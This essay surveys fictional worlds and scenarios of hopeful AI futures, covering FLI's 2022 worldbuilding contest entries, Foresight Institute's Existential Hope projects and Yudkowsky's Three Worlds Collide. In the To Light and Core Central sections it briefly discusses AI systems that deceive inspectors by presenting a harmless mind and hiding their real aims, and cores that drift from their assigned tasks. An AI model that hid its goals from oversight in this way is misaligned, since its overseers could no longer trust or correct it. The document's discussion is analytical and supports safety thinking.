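Mako Yass, a programmer from Auckland who calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer", won first prize with "To Light". In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about his world, he says he entered because other people had called the contest's requirements nearly impossible to meet. He thought they had a good point but had left some gaps in their argument, so he looked for a world their argument didn't rule out.

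Yass did not make things easy for himself. He assumes that AI will become dangerous abruptly, when a developer trains a system that starts to make its own plans and act on them. It would be stronger than its makers by then, and they could no longer switch it off. People usually get new things wrong the first time, and in this case they wouldn't get a second try. His solution is an inspection process, which works roughly like this:

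1. Before anyone builds a dangerous AI, researchers develop tools that find where a system stores its knowledge and translate it.
2. They use these tools to question a new system without going through the part of it that talks to people, so that it answers as it would answer itself.
3. One team discovers that its new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release.
4. The team's report frightens governments into forming a global alliance for safe AI.
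5. The alliance brings the best researchers together in secure virtual spaces, where they build a safe AGI.

Yass calls the test "demoncatting", short for demonstrating a cataclysmic trajectory. He avoided the word "catastrophic" because some enormous changes might be very good, and he didn't want governments to forbid them all.

The questions have to be about physical things, since a system's inner language may have no simple word for "human". An inspector might define a probable human as a place where calcium forms the shape of a skeleton, and could then ask how many such places the solar system will contain in 1,000 years if the system gets unrestricted internet access tomorrow. An answer near zero would be alarming, but it might only mean that people had chosen to give up their bodies, as many do in "To Light".

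Yass doesn't offer the test as proof that a system is safe. A system that expected an inspection could build a harmless mind for the inspectors to read and hide its real aims in a small part they couldn't decode. He admits he doesn't know how to prevent this. He also worries that systems built on large language models "know how to lie before they know how to care what the truth is".

But a test used as an alarm only has to work some of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test exposes one dangerous system in five, and that developers test ten of them. The chance of exposing at least one is about 89 per cent, which might be enough to persuade governments to act. If developers instead treated a clean result as permission to release, they would release about eight of the ten dangerous systems. The 89 per cent figure assumes that whether one system hides the danger is independent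 of whether the others do. If every clever system would think of hiding, testing ten may be little better than testing one.

Developers also need a reason to look for problems with their own products. Yass points out that no developer wants an AI to kill them, but he concedes that organisations don't always act that way. He would like vast public funding for safety programmes inside every AI research organisation.

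The alliance is the most ambitious part of the plan, and Yass thinks the world probably couldn't build one yet. He hopes virtual reality will help. By 2037, the average user in his world spends almost 90 per cent of their waking hours in it, wearing what look like ordinary glasses. They can meet someone from a rival laboratory as easily as a colleague, and Yass wonders how anyone could have an arms race under those conditions. But it still seems quite easy to have one, because people who meet often can keep secrets from each other.

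The tools in step 1 are more feasible. A government could pay for them now, and researchers could measure progress by giving a test system a secret goal and seeing whether inspectors find it. Before the contest, Yass saw no solution to the conflict between countries and was left hoping companies would do the right thing. Writing the entry gave him one possible solution, though he doesn't claim it will work.

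### The people who refuse to live longer

The safe AGI designs a pill called Brightmoss, which cures most diseases and greatly extends life. Drones shaped like doves distribute it for free. People can also go through "tempering", Yass's name for moving a mind into a stronger and more flexible form. He has no concrete idea how this would work, because he doesn't think anybody could know yet. Every human receives an equal share of humanity's future resources, along with excellent financial advice. Yass hopes this will keep wealth roughly equal, but isn't sure it would be enough without further redistribution.

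Some people refuse the pill, Brightmoss, and live in low-tech communities closer to nature. Brightmoss works as a living thing inside the body, so Yass chose a name that would sound friendly and medicinal. The people who refuse it name it after a flesh-eating fungus.

Yass thinks a good future must leave room for these people, though he considers each of their deaths a tragedy because "the entire future goes on without them". Nobody forces them to take the pill, and anyone who changes their mind is welcome, so most of what happens after the AI problem is solved is an effort to persuade them. Yass thinks very few people would live this way, and regrets that his stories never made this clear.

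He has a good reason to keep trying, because a woman who refuses the pill at seventy can still take it a year later, but nobody can reverse her death. However, the people persuading her may have gone through tempering, which gives them far greater mental powers than hers. If they know exactly which words would change her mind, it is hard to tell persuasion from pressure.

Yass avoids a struggle between humans and AI by having them merge. He argues that if people give control to an AI that really has their interests at heart, it will hand control straight back. People may still want different things from each other. In "To Light", delegates spend a week in relaxed discussion and agree on how to combine everybody's wishes. Yass has since listed this among the entry's jokes. He wrote it that way because he didn't want to help bring about endless conflict by predicting it.

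### From prediction markets to safe AI

Jackson Wagner, an aerospace engineer who had defended the contest's rules against Czynski, won a second prize with "Peace Through Prophecy". He said on an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* that after writing several long comments he realised he could have just entered. Holly Oatley, a history teacher, wrote the entry's two short stories, and Diana Gurvich made a mural of its fictional world's history.

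Much of their world is about new ways of making decisions, including prediction markets. In a prediction market, a share might pay $1 if a particular candidate wins an election. If the share costs 40 cents, the price implies that the candidate has about a 40 per cent chance of winning. A trader who thinks the chance is 60 per cent can expect to make 20 cents on each share, and pushes up the price by buying. In Wagner's America, people use such markets to estimate how a policy would affect what society wants.

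Liquid democracy lets people lend out their votes. A nurse who knows little about AI could give hers to an engineer she trusts, who could pass both votes on to a safety researcher. People can also move to "affinity cities", communities built around a shared interest. Wagner compares these to Próspera, a small city in Honduras that is allowed to write its own business regulations.

The route from these institutions to safe AI goes like this:

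1. Cities and governments try out many new institutions.
2. Prediction markets give governments better forecasts, and liquid democracy gives more influence to people whom others trust on a subject.
3. AI develops at full speed with no international coordination. American and Chinese military systems misread each other's movements, and both countries think they are being invaded.
4. They narrowly avoid a war, and the fright persuades all countries to research AI safety together and suppress powerful AI everywhere else.
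5. Researchers use the extra time to make more intelligent systems safe.

In Wagner's outline, the near-war gets governments to act. The markets and lent votes probably matter more for what governments do next, since a frightened government might just as easily buy more weapons. A market could estimate the chance of another near-war with and without the agreement, and a safety researcher to whom thousands of people had lent their votes could press for whichever option looked better.

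The host doubted that a market could forecast the effects of an economic policy, because voters' beliefs determine the result of an election, but a crowd's average belief about a policy may be wrong. Wagner replied that people who know little tend to stay out of a market, while someone with a detailed computer model or a very firm belief has a reason to bet heavily. This works best if people who are firmly wrong lose their money quickly, as they do when a market settles every few months.

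Markets are much worse at pricing the most important danger, which is that AI kills everyone. A share that pays $1 if that happens is worthless because nobody will be left to collect, so its price would stay near zero however great the danger. Governments would have to ask about smaller events instead, such as serious accidents in the next two years, and guess how those relate to the larger risk.

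Wagner is excited about prediction markets and affinity cities, but says nobody has really tried them and many problems remain to be solved. This is partly why he wants a world with many different communities, where people can find out what works. Cities can safely experiment with their own property law, but the agreement on AI has to bind all of them, because it would be useless if a city could experiment with its own superintelligence.

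### One AI for the whole world

"Core Central", the Cambridge team's second-prize entry, relies much less on variety and describes a world with a single AGI. A central system oversees a branching network of other cores, each responsible for an area such as health, education, the economy or a continent. Smaller cores look after particular communities. People interact with avatars at the edges of the network, which they experience as separate beings but which stay in constant contact with the centre.

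John Burden, one of the team, got the idea partly from octopuses, which have much of their brain in their arms. He explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on "Core Central" that signals take time to cross the world, and that the delay would be almost agonising for such a fast mind. So the outer parts need to act for themselves. If a clinic ran out of vaccine, for example, a local core might reroute a lorry at once, while the health and economy cores bargained over who would go without.

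Burden wants only one such system because he thinks two could be dangerous even if both meant well. Slightly different values might lead them into a power struggle, with humanity caught between them. His argument applies only to AGIs that act in the world on their own initiative. Ordinary assistants and image-recognition programs remain available in "Core Central", perhaps with more regulation.

The system spreads without military force. Countries that adopt it in government become better places to live, so their neighbours want it too. By 2043 every government uses it, and in 2045 they are about to vote on merging into a single government. Burden expects small countries to gain a voice and historically powerful ones to lose some of their standing. He is still not sure how he feels about the disparity between countries with the system and those without it.

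The vote may come too late to matter much. A country that rejects the merger will still have the same AI in its administration as every other country. To become independent it would need its own system, and by Burden's argument that system would be weaker. Some people in one of the team's stories want a local AI that is less intelligent but separate. Burden hopes the government would deal with whatever made them unhappy, and leaves the rest for later.

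To keep the system safe, researchers use "intent analysis", which examines both an AI's goal and how it plans to reach it. Burden takes an example from a Tom Scott video, in which an AI built to enforce copyright erases unlicensed music from people's memories. Examining the AI's plan would reveal the danger, even though its goal of protecting musicians sounds harmless. Burden admits that nobody knows how to do this analysis, and that an AI might deceive its inspectors or even itself.

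An organisation made up of about 10,000 people and parts of the AI also watches for cores that go wrong, and the system would cut out a bad one like a tumour. The host asked about a core that merely wanted to write beautiful music. Burden thought it might be given a new job, but asked how anyone could be sure that a core which had drifted from education to gardening wouldn't drift on to murder. He also said the organisation can only keep a good system on course and could not have aligned it initially. The world therefore depends on somebody having already solved the hardest part, which is aligning the AI.

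The cores collect a great deal of personal data. Burden minds this less than he would if people were looking at it, because such an alien machine wouldn't judge him. He assumes people could opt out, but that those who stayed in might get more benefits. If a cancer patient gets the best treatment only by sharing everything, her choice isn't very free.

### How seven academics agreed

Lara Mani, who studies how to communicate catastrophic risks, brought the team together. Burden works on the risks and capabilities of AI, and Henry Shevlin on whether AI could be conscious. The others were Beba Cibralic, Jessica Bland, Clarissa Rios Rojas and Catherine Richards. At first each worked on their own part of the world. They enjoyed talking about it so much that they made little progress until the deadline forced them to write things down and make the parts fit.

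They managed this without settling every argument. The world's inhabitants in 2045 have many disputes, for instance about whether anyone can measure a good life, and the host suggested that these had grown out of the team's discussions. Shevlin thought having so many authors made the world more realistic, because it was like adding an element of chance. He had also wanted messy politics, and complained that in *Star Trek* human conflict seems to disappear by magic.

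Not everyone was equally convinced by centralisation. Mani called a unified world a nice goal to aim for but didn't know how realistic it was. The team worried that one approach would not suit every region, and the community-level cores were partly meant to address this. The finished world is something like a compromise between a single authority and local variety, although the centre keeps the final say.

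Optimism was also hard for people whose job is to think about disasters. Mani said that some of them had never tried to imagine a good future, and that they held back for much of the process. She enjoyed it once they relaxed, and found that it opened up new ways of talking about risk.

### The other five worlds

"Crossing Points" has only a few AGIs, because they turn out to need enormous computing power. A UN consortium regulates them, and most people use simpler tools, such as personal tutors that teach new skills and household robots that do much of the physical work. A universal basic income supports people whose jobs have disappeared. The technology still fails people its makers overlooked, such as an Indonesian grandfather whose medical AI doesn't understand his dialect. Data is also hard to keep private, and a violent anti-technology group has formed in response to some of these problems.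 Vanessa Hanschke, who co-wrote the piece with Elaine Czech and others, told the host of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* that she could not picture technology ever becoming fully accessible, since people's needs keep changing. Czech thought it would feel dystopian to change human nature.

The team therefore tries to work around aggression instead of removing it. One AGI decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes to prevent conflict, and countries start to fight over who controls it. The AGI responds by creating a virtual war in which they compete for shares of control. This is ingenious, but it works only if the losers accept the result, and a country with a large real army might not.

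In "Digital Nations", rising seas drive most Tongans from their islands, and the UN recognises Tonga as a state without land. Other scattered communities follow, and a person can belong to several. People raise AIs called digital persons in nurseries, and some of these AIs later found nations of their own. Progress against climate change and inequality is slow, and inequality hardly improves until the digital persons suggest new approaches. Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley wrote the entry in Kenya, partly to offer a less Western view. Less than a year after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the winners, Tuvalu revealed real plans to become a digital nation, which Kamande found both striking and sad. Whitaker told the host of FLI's *Imagine* that their imagined world "isn't a utopia", and that people would always need physical contact. They would also need somewhere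 to live, and a digital passport would help only if countries with land accepted it.

"Computing Counsel" surrounds each person with AI advisers that try to satisfy their desires. Advertisers and ad-blockers have fought until the internet as we know it collapsed, and people now spend their time with perhaps 20 to 100 friends, whom they can impress with things they make even though they can't compete with the whole world. AI-generated art can suit a person so well that they can't look away. Some people reject such pleasures and use a treatment that resets the brain to remove their sexual desire. Members of the authors' art club objected that people wouldn't alter themselves like this. Mark L, one of the three authors, told the host of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* that lonely people might, if the desire only caused them pain. He could not say which desires people should want to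 keep. He also conceded that humans in this world are no longer needed for most intellectual work, and stay at the centre because their AIs were built to care about them.

In "Hall of Mirrors", where people keep AGI at a distance, narrower AI greatly improves medicine and therapy. But inequality persists, and AI divides society into separate media bubbles whose members can't reconcile their views. The Future of Life Institute adds that the bubbles help sustain the people inside them, and asks whether listeners can get excited about a world with these trade-offs. Someone who feels lonely today might, especially if their bubble were friendly. But people in different bubbles would find it hard to agree about a shared danger, or on whether to keep AGI at a distance.

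In "AI for the People", AI lets people communicate with animals. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* episode with Chi Rainer Bornfree discusses whether this could create more empathy between species and change how humans see their place in nature. Of the eight worlds, it is the only one whose episode focuses on animals. Understanding animals would also make it harder for people to go on eating them, because a farmer who understood a pig's complaint would have to respond to it or knowingly ignore it.

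### The eight worlds compared

The answers in this table come from the interviews for six worlds and from FLI's short summaries for "Hall of Mirrors" and "AI for the People", not from the written entries. A dash means the summary doesn't answer that question.

| World | How people keep AI safe | Who holds power | Leading AI systems | Inequality | What people live for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To Light** | They read a system's expectations before release, and a global alliance builds the AGI. | Humanity and the AI, which merge | One | Almost none, because everyone gets an equal share of resources | Long life, new forms of existence and peace |
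| **Peace Through Prophecy** | Countries research safety together and suppress other powerful AI. | Nations and many self-governing communities | Many at first, then a joint programme | The agreement sets limits on it | Communities that they choose and help to run |
| **Core Central** | They examine the AI's plans and remove cores that go wrong. | Governments that rely on the AI, and perhaps soon a single one | One, with many cores | The AI tries to reduce it | Many different things, with help from the AI |
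| **Crossing Points** | A UN consortium regulates a few expensive AGIs. | Mostly governments and companies | A few | Basic income helps, but technology still neglects some groups | Creativity, learning and helping others |
| **Digital Nations** | They raise AIs in nurseries. | States with and without land | Many | Falls late, with help from AIs | Relationships and shared communities |
| **Computing Counsel** | They build AIs to need a human at the centre. | People with AI advisers, and competing companies | Several for each person | Companies redistribute their rivals' wealth to their own customers | Friends, and making things for them |
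| **Hall of Mirrors** | They keep AGI away from practical affairs. | — | — | Persists | Life within their own media bubble |
| **AI for the People** | — | — | — | — | Perhaps a closer relationship with animals |

In three of these worlds, people begin to take safety seriously after a scare: an inspection result in "To Light", a near-war in "Peace Through Prophecy", and a series of AIs that get out of control in "Core Central". A scare is useful only if it moves governments to act and everyone survives it, and nobody can responsibly arrange a near-war. "To Light" depends least on luck, because researchers can look for signs of danger before anyone gets hurt.

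"Crossing Points" relies on AGI being too expensive for all but a few organisations, a condition that people control even less. This makes its consortium's job easy, which is what Kokotajlo meant by easy mode. If the cost fell a hundredfold, the same inspectors would have to watch thousands of owners, some of whom would not want to be found. A government could then partly recreate that condition by restricting the sale of the necessary chips.

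The sharpest disagreement is between "Core Central" and "Computing Counsel". Burden's "Core Central" puts one machine in charge of everything, because he fears that even two powerful AIs with slightly different aims could end up fighting. Mark L's "Computing Counsel" gives each person several AIs that work for that person alone, so two neighbours who disagree about a fence would each have a team of tireless experts. If Burden is right, billions of such teams could be far more dangerous than the people they work for. If he is wrong, the people of "Core Central" have handed control to one machine to prevent a war that would never have happened.

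## What have the existential-hope projects produced?

The Foresight Institute has built a programme around the kind of exercise that FLI tried in 2022. Its Existential Hope team has held a worldbuilding challenge set in 2045, offered $10,000 for a meme, taught a free course on imagining 2035, and published two long scenarios with experts' help.

### Who runs Existential Hope and who pays for it

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986. Much later, Drexler argued that vast shared gains could give rivals a reason not to fight. According to Foresight's *About* page, Beatrice Erkers directs Existential Hope. Allison Duettmann founded its website and has hosted its podcast with Erkers. By 2023 Foresight was also holding Existential Hope events, and the speakers at *Existential Hope Day* included the philosopher Toby Ord and the economist Robin Hanson.

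Most of the programme's regular work is communication. On its podcast, experts describe the future they want and how their work contributes to it. Its newsletter has over 17,000 subscribers, by Foresight Institute's count. The programme also supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs a year, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page. Foresight Institute's *XHope TAI Institutions Hackathon* (2024) describes a two-day event that Foresight and FLI held in San Francisco in February 2024, where people designed institutions to steer advanced AI.

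Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined existential hope as a probability, but the Existential Hope project defines it for its newsletter readers as the belief that people can build a flourishing future. The newsletter can strengthen that belief directly, though it can raise the probability only if some of its 17,000 readers go on to do something useful.

FLI's and Foresight's efforts are less independent than they look. FLI has funded Foresight's programme. In its grant notice *Foresight Institute* (2026), FLI recommends $485,000 to expand the programme, with the aim of creating "compelling, actionable visions" and involving more of the world. In *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, FLI also lists Foresight's course and scenarios as part of its own work. Anthony Aguirre, who explained the rules of FLI's contest, lectures on Foresight's course and advised on one of the scenarios.

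### Cities of Orare

Participants in the 2045 challenge could take a virtual course on climate change, the risks of AI and the ethics of new technologies. The second-place team wrote "Rising Choir", in which robots help with personal care and a system called V.O.I.C.E. changes how people take part in democracy, according to Existential Hope. The winning world, "Cities of Orare", is also about democracy.

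In Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, an interview with the contest winners, Duettmann and Erkers describe a world whose people use AI-powered prediction markets called Orare to make policy and distribute wealth. The markets spread across Africa and then the world, power moves away from central governments, and health and incomes improve.

Suppose a city can afford either a clinic or new water pipes, and wants to use such markets to choose the one that would lead to fewer child deaths. It opens one market for each option, where traders bet on how many children will die next year if the city chooses that option. Traders get back any money they bet on the option the city rejects. If prices imply 40 deaths with the clinic and 30 with the pipes, the city lays the pipes. Robin Hanson has long proposed governing like this, with voters choosing the goals and market prices determining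 the policies.

Few people would spend two days studying a small city's water supply to win $50, so these markets attract hardly any informed traders on local questions. An AI could solve this problem by doing the research for a few dollars. But if every trader uses the same AI, a thousand traders may be no better informed than one.

Markets also give more weight to people with more money, which conflicts with the hope of making decisions more democratic. A pipe company that stood to earn $5 million from the contract could afford to lose $100,000 to push the price in its favor. Other traders could profit by betting against the company, but only if they could tell that the price was wrong.

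Even honest traders can produce a misleading price. If they expect the city to choose the clinic only during an epidemic, they will predict more deaths with the clinic than with the pipes, even though the clinic might save more lives.

"Cities of Orare" still offers an idea that people could try. A city could open prediction markets on one decision next year, then compare the number of deaths forecast for the option it chose with the actual number. Wagner's "Peace Through Prophecy", which describes much the same institution, won a prize from FLI, so prediction markets have now done well in both contests. This may only reflect their popularity among people who enter such contests.

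### A world in five assignments

Foresight Institute's later course, *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*, takes about an hour and a half and requires no technical knowledge. Its organisers say they wanted to collect visions not only from technologists and policymakers but from other people too. In their LessWrong announcement, *Worldbuilding Hopeful AI Futures*, they admitted that the course was "probably not breaking new conceptual ground" for readers who already worried about AI, so it seems fairest to judge it as teaching rather than research.

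Every student starts from the same premise. In 2035, AI is powerful but is still a tool that people direct. It has sped up medicine, energy and space science. It has also badly disrupted office work, and policies such as a basic income haven't kept up, so many people are being left behind. Students then work through five assignments in Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*:

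1. They name something that gives them hope and turn it into a one-line vision.
2. They choose a technology and describe how AI helps it, who develops it and what goes wrong.
3. They list three to five values and design a way of governing that protects at least two of them.
4. They work out how the world got from today to 2035.
5. They sum up the world, including a new institution and a crisis its people overcame.

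The fourth assignment uses backcasting, which means starting with a desired future and working out what must happen first. Students write down what happened in 2030 and 2033, what marked success in 2035 and what might prevent it. They also name one thing somebody could do today.

One student world, "The Dawn of the Living Council", is a good test of backcasting. In it, the big companies' centralised networks have failed by 2035 and advanced open-source AI has replaced them. The following steps are invented to illustrate how backcasting from that world might work. By 2033, hospitals and tax offices would have to move their records to the new systems. That would require somebody to have paid to train good open models by about 2030. Today, a city council could pay for an open system in its libraries and find out what it costs to maintain. The obvious obstacle is that anyone who can copy a powerful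 model can also remove its safeguards.

In this exercise, students move from a vague picture to a specific decision about a library budget, and many longer visions are never that concrete. But it's easy to write a chain of events that leads to the outcome you want. Students don't have to estimate how likely any step is, or explain why the companies would fail at the right time.

Students do have to say which part of their plan might be too idealistic or too easy, a risk Kokotajlo wanted FLI to warn its entrants about. The question may help them notice where they have assumed good luck, but it doesn't address the assumption Foresight makes for them. Foresight's premise is that AI is still a tool in 2035, so they don't have to explain how people kept it under control. The premise assumes much less good luck with jobs and inequality, so students have to solve those problems.

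The gallery of student worlds has ten pages, with eight worlds on the first. One of those eight is a test of the submission form, labelled as such by its author. Another, "Equilibrium", combines human care with "flawless artificial intelligence" in medicine. No hospital is free of errors, so a more useful version might explain what doctors do when the AI gets a diagnosis wrong.

In 2026 Foresight added a contest for people who had taken the course. It offered $5,000 for the best world and five prizes of $1,000 in categories such as best institution and best visuals. Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page lists four criteria: imagination, ambition with some connection to reality, coherence and hopefulness. Judges wanted to be able to trace a path from today to each world, a slightly stricter test of plausibility than FLI's. Entrants could use AI tools, which makes it harder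 to tell whether a world reflects their own hopes.

In a comment on Beatrice Erkers's launch announcement, *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, one student wrote after the first section that "Crafting my vision of the future felt really empowering." This is good evidence that the course can improve a student's mood, but Foresight could learn more by asking students a year later whether they, or anyone else, had done the one thing they said somebody could do today.

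### Why 2035 and not 2045

Foresight kept FLI's year, 2045, for its own challenge, then moved to 2035 without explaining why in the course announcements or worksheet. Faster progress in AI is one likely reason, since a world twenty years away is harder to imagine if so much could change in five. The new date also suits backcasting, because a student in 2026 who sets a milestone for 2030 can check it in four years.

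A world set as early as 2035 can't plausibly include anyone who has lived to 200 or watched their descendants branch into many families. Yudkowsky's warning that a good future should frighten us also matters less when that future is nine years away rather than ninety, so these worlds can be reassuring without being dishonest.

Foresight changed both the date and the technology, requiring its students to leave out the AGI that FLI's entrants had to include. A student who expects AGI by 2030 therefore has to suppose that people could have built it and decided not to. That decision would need a long explanation, which Foresight has tried to provide.

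### AI Pathways

Erkers and Linda Petrini wrote Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (August 2025), which describes two scenarios for the years to 2035. They chose futures that people often mention but rarely work out in detail.

In the Tool AI scenario, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI without building it, by using advanced systems with a limited scope and little ability to act on their own. For example, a tool might rank 10,000 molecules by how likely they are to kill a bacterium, and a chemist would decide which ones to test. An AI agent, by contrast, might choose the disease, order the chemicals and run the tests itself.

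The difficulty is that if the chemist takes a week over a decision an agent could make in a minute, her company has a strong reason to stop asking her. Making companies pay for harm their agents do might weaken that reason, at least where courts work well. On their podcast, Erkers and her colleagues asked Aguirre to test the scenario against problems like these, including incentives, liability and whether it could happen.

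The d/acc scenario takes its name from Vitalik Buterin's idea of decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In it, people speed up technologies that protect them and avoid giving any government or company control over everything. Better vaccines, for example, protect a country from an engineered virus even if nobody finds out who made it. But a laboratory that can design vaccines quickly may also learn how to make a virus that evades them, and spreading power widely means more people can misuse it.

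Erkers discussed combining the two paths in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). This may be difficult, because keeping AI a tool requires someone to stop companies and countries from building agents, and supporters of d/acc are wary of anyone with that much power. Inspectors from several rival countries might be an acceptable compromise, since none of those countries could control the technology alone.

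The scenarios differ from contest entries mostly in who worked on them and how outsiders can test them:

| | FLI contest entry | Foresight course world | AI Pathways scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year** | 2045 | 2035 | 2035 |
| **Author** | Anyone, alone or in a team | Anyone who takes the course | Two writers, with advice from 13 named people |
| **Form** | Timeline, stories, answers and artwork | Short answers on a worksheet | Long report with a timeline, conditions and trade-offs |
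| **Outside test** | Judges and public feedback | Judges, for those who enter the 2026 contest | Public forecasts of important milestones |

Each scenario had different advisers, 26 in all, including Buterin, the economist Anton Korinek and Owen Cotton-Barratt. An economist can tell a writer that wages wouldn't behave as the story requires, and few contest entrants would have had such advice. But Foresight Institute says the advisers don't necessarily endorse the scenarios, so the list doesn't show whether Korinek thought the final version was likely or only more plausible than the first draft.

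The forecasts are a more important difference. Foresight worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to turn milestones from each scenario into questions. Anyone can submit probabilities for these until 2030. Foresight also split $5,000 among the eight people who wrote the best comments. If forecasters give a milestone a 3 per cent chance, readers know that the scenario depends on something unlikely. Public forecasts make it much harder to hide the lucky assumptions that worried Kokotajlo.

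The milestone forecasts don't measure how likely a whole scenario is. If a scenario needs five milestones and each has a 60 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 8 per cent if they are independent, but could be as high as 60 per cent if they all happen or all fail together. The forecasts also can't establish that reaching the milestones would be good. A low forecast may identify where extra effort would help most, so it is not always a reason to give up.

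Foresight Institute's *Two New AI Futures Mapped Out* calls its scenarios "not predictions or endorsements" and suggests that policymakers check how their proposals would hold up in each one. A minister who did this would find that funding vaccines looks sensible in both, while a single world regulator might help keep AI a tool but would go against the whole idea of d/acc. The scenarios are therefore useful in practice even to a minister who believes in neither.

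But a policy could work in both hopeful futures and still fail badly if somebody builds a dangerous AGI in 2029, so this kind of test needs more than those two. FLI's website *Tomorrow's AI*, from the same month, covers both good and bad outcomes in 13 scenarios.

### Memes, games and films

For its $10,000 Meme Prize, Existential Hope asked for a meme that conveyed a positive and scientifically grounded vision. It reasoned that dystopian memes already shape how people picture the future, and that hopeful ones might spread just as fast. It suggested subjects such as abundant energy and the end of infectious disease. This could work, since a meme has room for only one improvement, and people in Karnofsky's survey preferred single improvements to whole societies. But a meme is too short to explain how anyone would achieve the improvement.

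Other organisations have also asked for creative work about AI. *Keep The Future Human*, a proposal for surviving the arrival of human-level AI, invites readers to enter a contest and calls for positive visions and ideas for reaching them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had asked thousands of people in over 70 countries what they thought about AI, and its *Global Dialogues Challenge* invited entrants to make something from those answers. More than 500 people from 30 countries took part, producing stories, films, games, poems, research papers and benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems).

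CIP's judges scored the entries on storytelling, creativity and applicability, so a gloomy film could score as well as a cheerful one. Still, the method could help with Karnofsky's complaint that utopias suit only people like their authors. A writer who assumes that everybody wants to stop working might find that many people in another country are proud of their jobs and afraid of losing them. The benchmarks could be useful sooner than the stories, because a developer can run one on a new model and change the model if it does badly.

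## How do longer stories and scenarios portray a good outcome?

Writers outside the contests could choose their own dates and politics, but a story still needs some trouble, and a future in which everything has gone well doesn't supply much. Some writers put the trouble before the good outcome. Karnofsky's list of utopian fiction, for example, includes only the eight-chapter epilogue of *Worth the Candle*, a 254-chapter web novel. Other writers begin after things have gone well and bring in trouble from outside. A few make almost everyone in the story happy but give the reader reasons to worry.

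### Two endings for "Three Worlds Collide"

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) takes place about five hundred years after humans cured ageing and learned to travel between stars. He wrote it to illustrate ideas about metaethics, the study of what moral words mean. The conflict comes from outside human society, when a human ship investigating an exploded star meets two alien species.

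The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and take days to die, and they regard this as the heart of morality. The Superhappies have removed pain from their own lives. They find human suffering about as hard to tolerate as humans find the Babyeaters. They are also far more powerful than either of the others, and they propose a compromise:

- The Babyeaters will eat their children only before the children become conscious.
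- Humans will give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- The Superhappies will acquire a sense of humour, make art that humans like and learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures.
- To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies will also have extra infants and eat them before they become conscious.

The Superhappies have a good argument for the second item. A child with a broken finger only wants the pain to stop, and has none of the theories about its meaning that human adults use to defend pain.

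Yudkowsky wrote two endings and let his readers decide which one really happened. The second would become the "True Ending" only if someone suggested it in the comments on *Three Worlds Decide* before he posted the first, and several people did. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, he posted the "Normal Ending" on 4 February 2009. In it, humanity accepts the bargain. A quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when they hear the terms, and many parents on Earth kill their children. Everyone else loses the ability to suffer, and the captain, Akon, lives happily ever after.

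In the True Ending, an official called the Confessor stuns Akon and takes command of the ship. He has the crew blow up the star of a human colony of fifteen billion people, which closes the only route from the Superhappies to the rest of humanity. The colonists have less than four hours' warning, too little time to evacuate even a tenth of the children.

Many readers weren't sure this was the better ending. One commenter on *Interlude with the Confessor*, the fourth part of the story, pointed out that the Superhappies explore the universe and learn things while being happy, and said "I could go for that." All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* argues that this undermines Yudkowsky's message. People usually object to a life of engineered pleasure because they picture someone lying in a room with an electrode in their brain, but the Superhappies have friends, make discoveries and are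 delighted to meet strangers.

If the endings differed only in whether people still felt pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, it would be very hard to justify killing billions of people to keep them. The stronger reason to resist is that the Superhappies intend to change every human being without letting anyone refuse, even those who would rather die, and afterwards nobody will want to change back. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested switching pain off by default and letting people turn it on if they chose. None of Yudkowsky's characters proposes this, but it would meet the Superhappies' point about children while leaving adults as they are, and it seems better than both of his endings.

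### The Confessor's history

The story also has a conflict inside the good future. The Confessor is one of the few living people born on the old Earth, where he was a thief and drug dealer. To explain how things improved, he tells Akon that someone with one bee sting will pay a lot for a remedy, but someone with five cares less about removing just one. In the same way, people who wanted to help others once split their efforts among ten thousand urgent causes and got nowhere. As the economy grew and wars became rarer, there was more money for fewer causes, until the whole planet could turn its attention to any new problem.

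Progress could plausibly speed up this way. If a fixed budget covers 10,000 causes and people solve half of them, each remaining cause gets twice as much. But people probably solve the easy problems first, so the last few might need far more than their share of the budget. The Confessor doesn't mention superintelligent AI, and he covers the whole route to utopia in one short speech.

The Confessor then says that he and others of his generation were so appalled when their children legalized non-consensual sex that they nearly tried to overthrow the government. Akon, who grew up afterwards, assumes that his ancestors were prudes and can't imagine what harm they feared. The Confessor doesn't try to explain. He says that people who remember so much disaster are too cautious to lead, which is why they now only advise.

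Yudkowsky was applying his view that a good future would shock us, and he did shock his readers. He added a note saying that he supports the present law. In the comments he explained that the society he imagined had moved the boundaries of consent rather than abolished them. Some readers tried to make the custom harmless by supposing that everyone carried a tiny security robot, or that the word now meant something closer to a tickling match. Another reader objected that a harmless custom wouldn't really be shocking.

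One woman commented that men use rape to torture and dominate women, and that Yudkowsky should have thought about this before "tossing it off as a badly explained line". Her criticism is fair. A writer can make any custom acceptable by inventing people who don't mind it, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain why his characters don't. A later commenter noted that many of the changes that offended earlier generations gave people more rights. This one takes away the right to refuse, so it is a poor example of progress that only looks like harm.

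The True Ending is also hard to reconcile with the Confessor's speech. He tells Akon that only the young may decide humanity's future, then stuns him and decides it himself. He says he is only stepping in front of a bullet, but his decision also sacrifices a whole colony. If he was right to act, the young people's society was less able to look after itself than he had claimed.

### A good outcome with ponies

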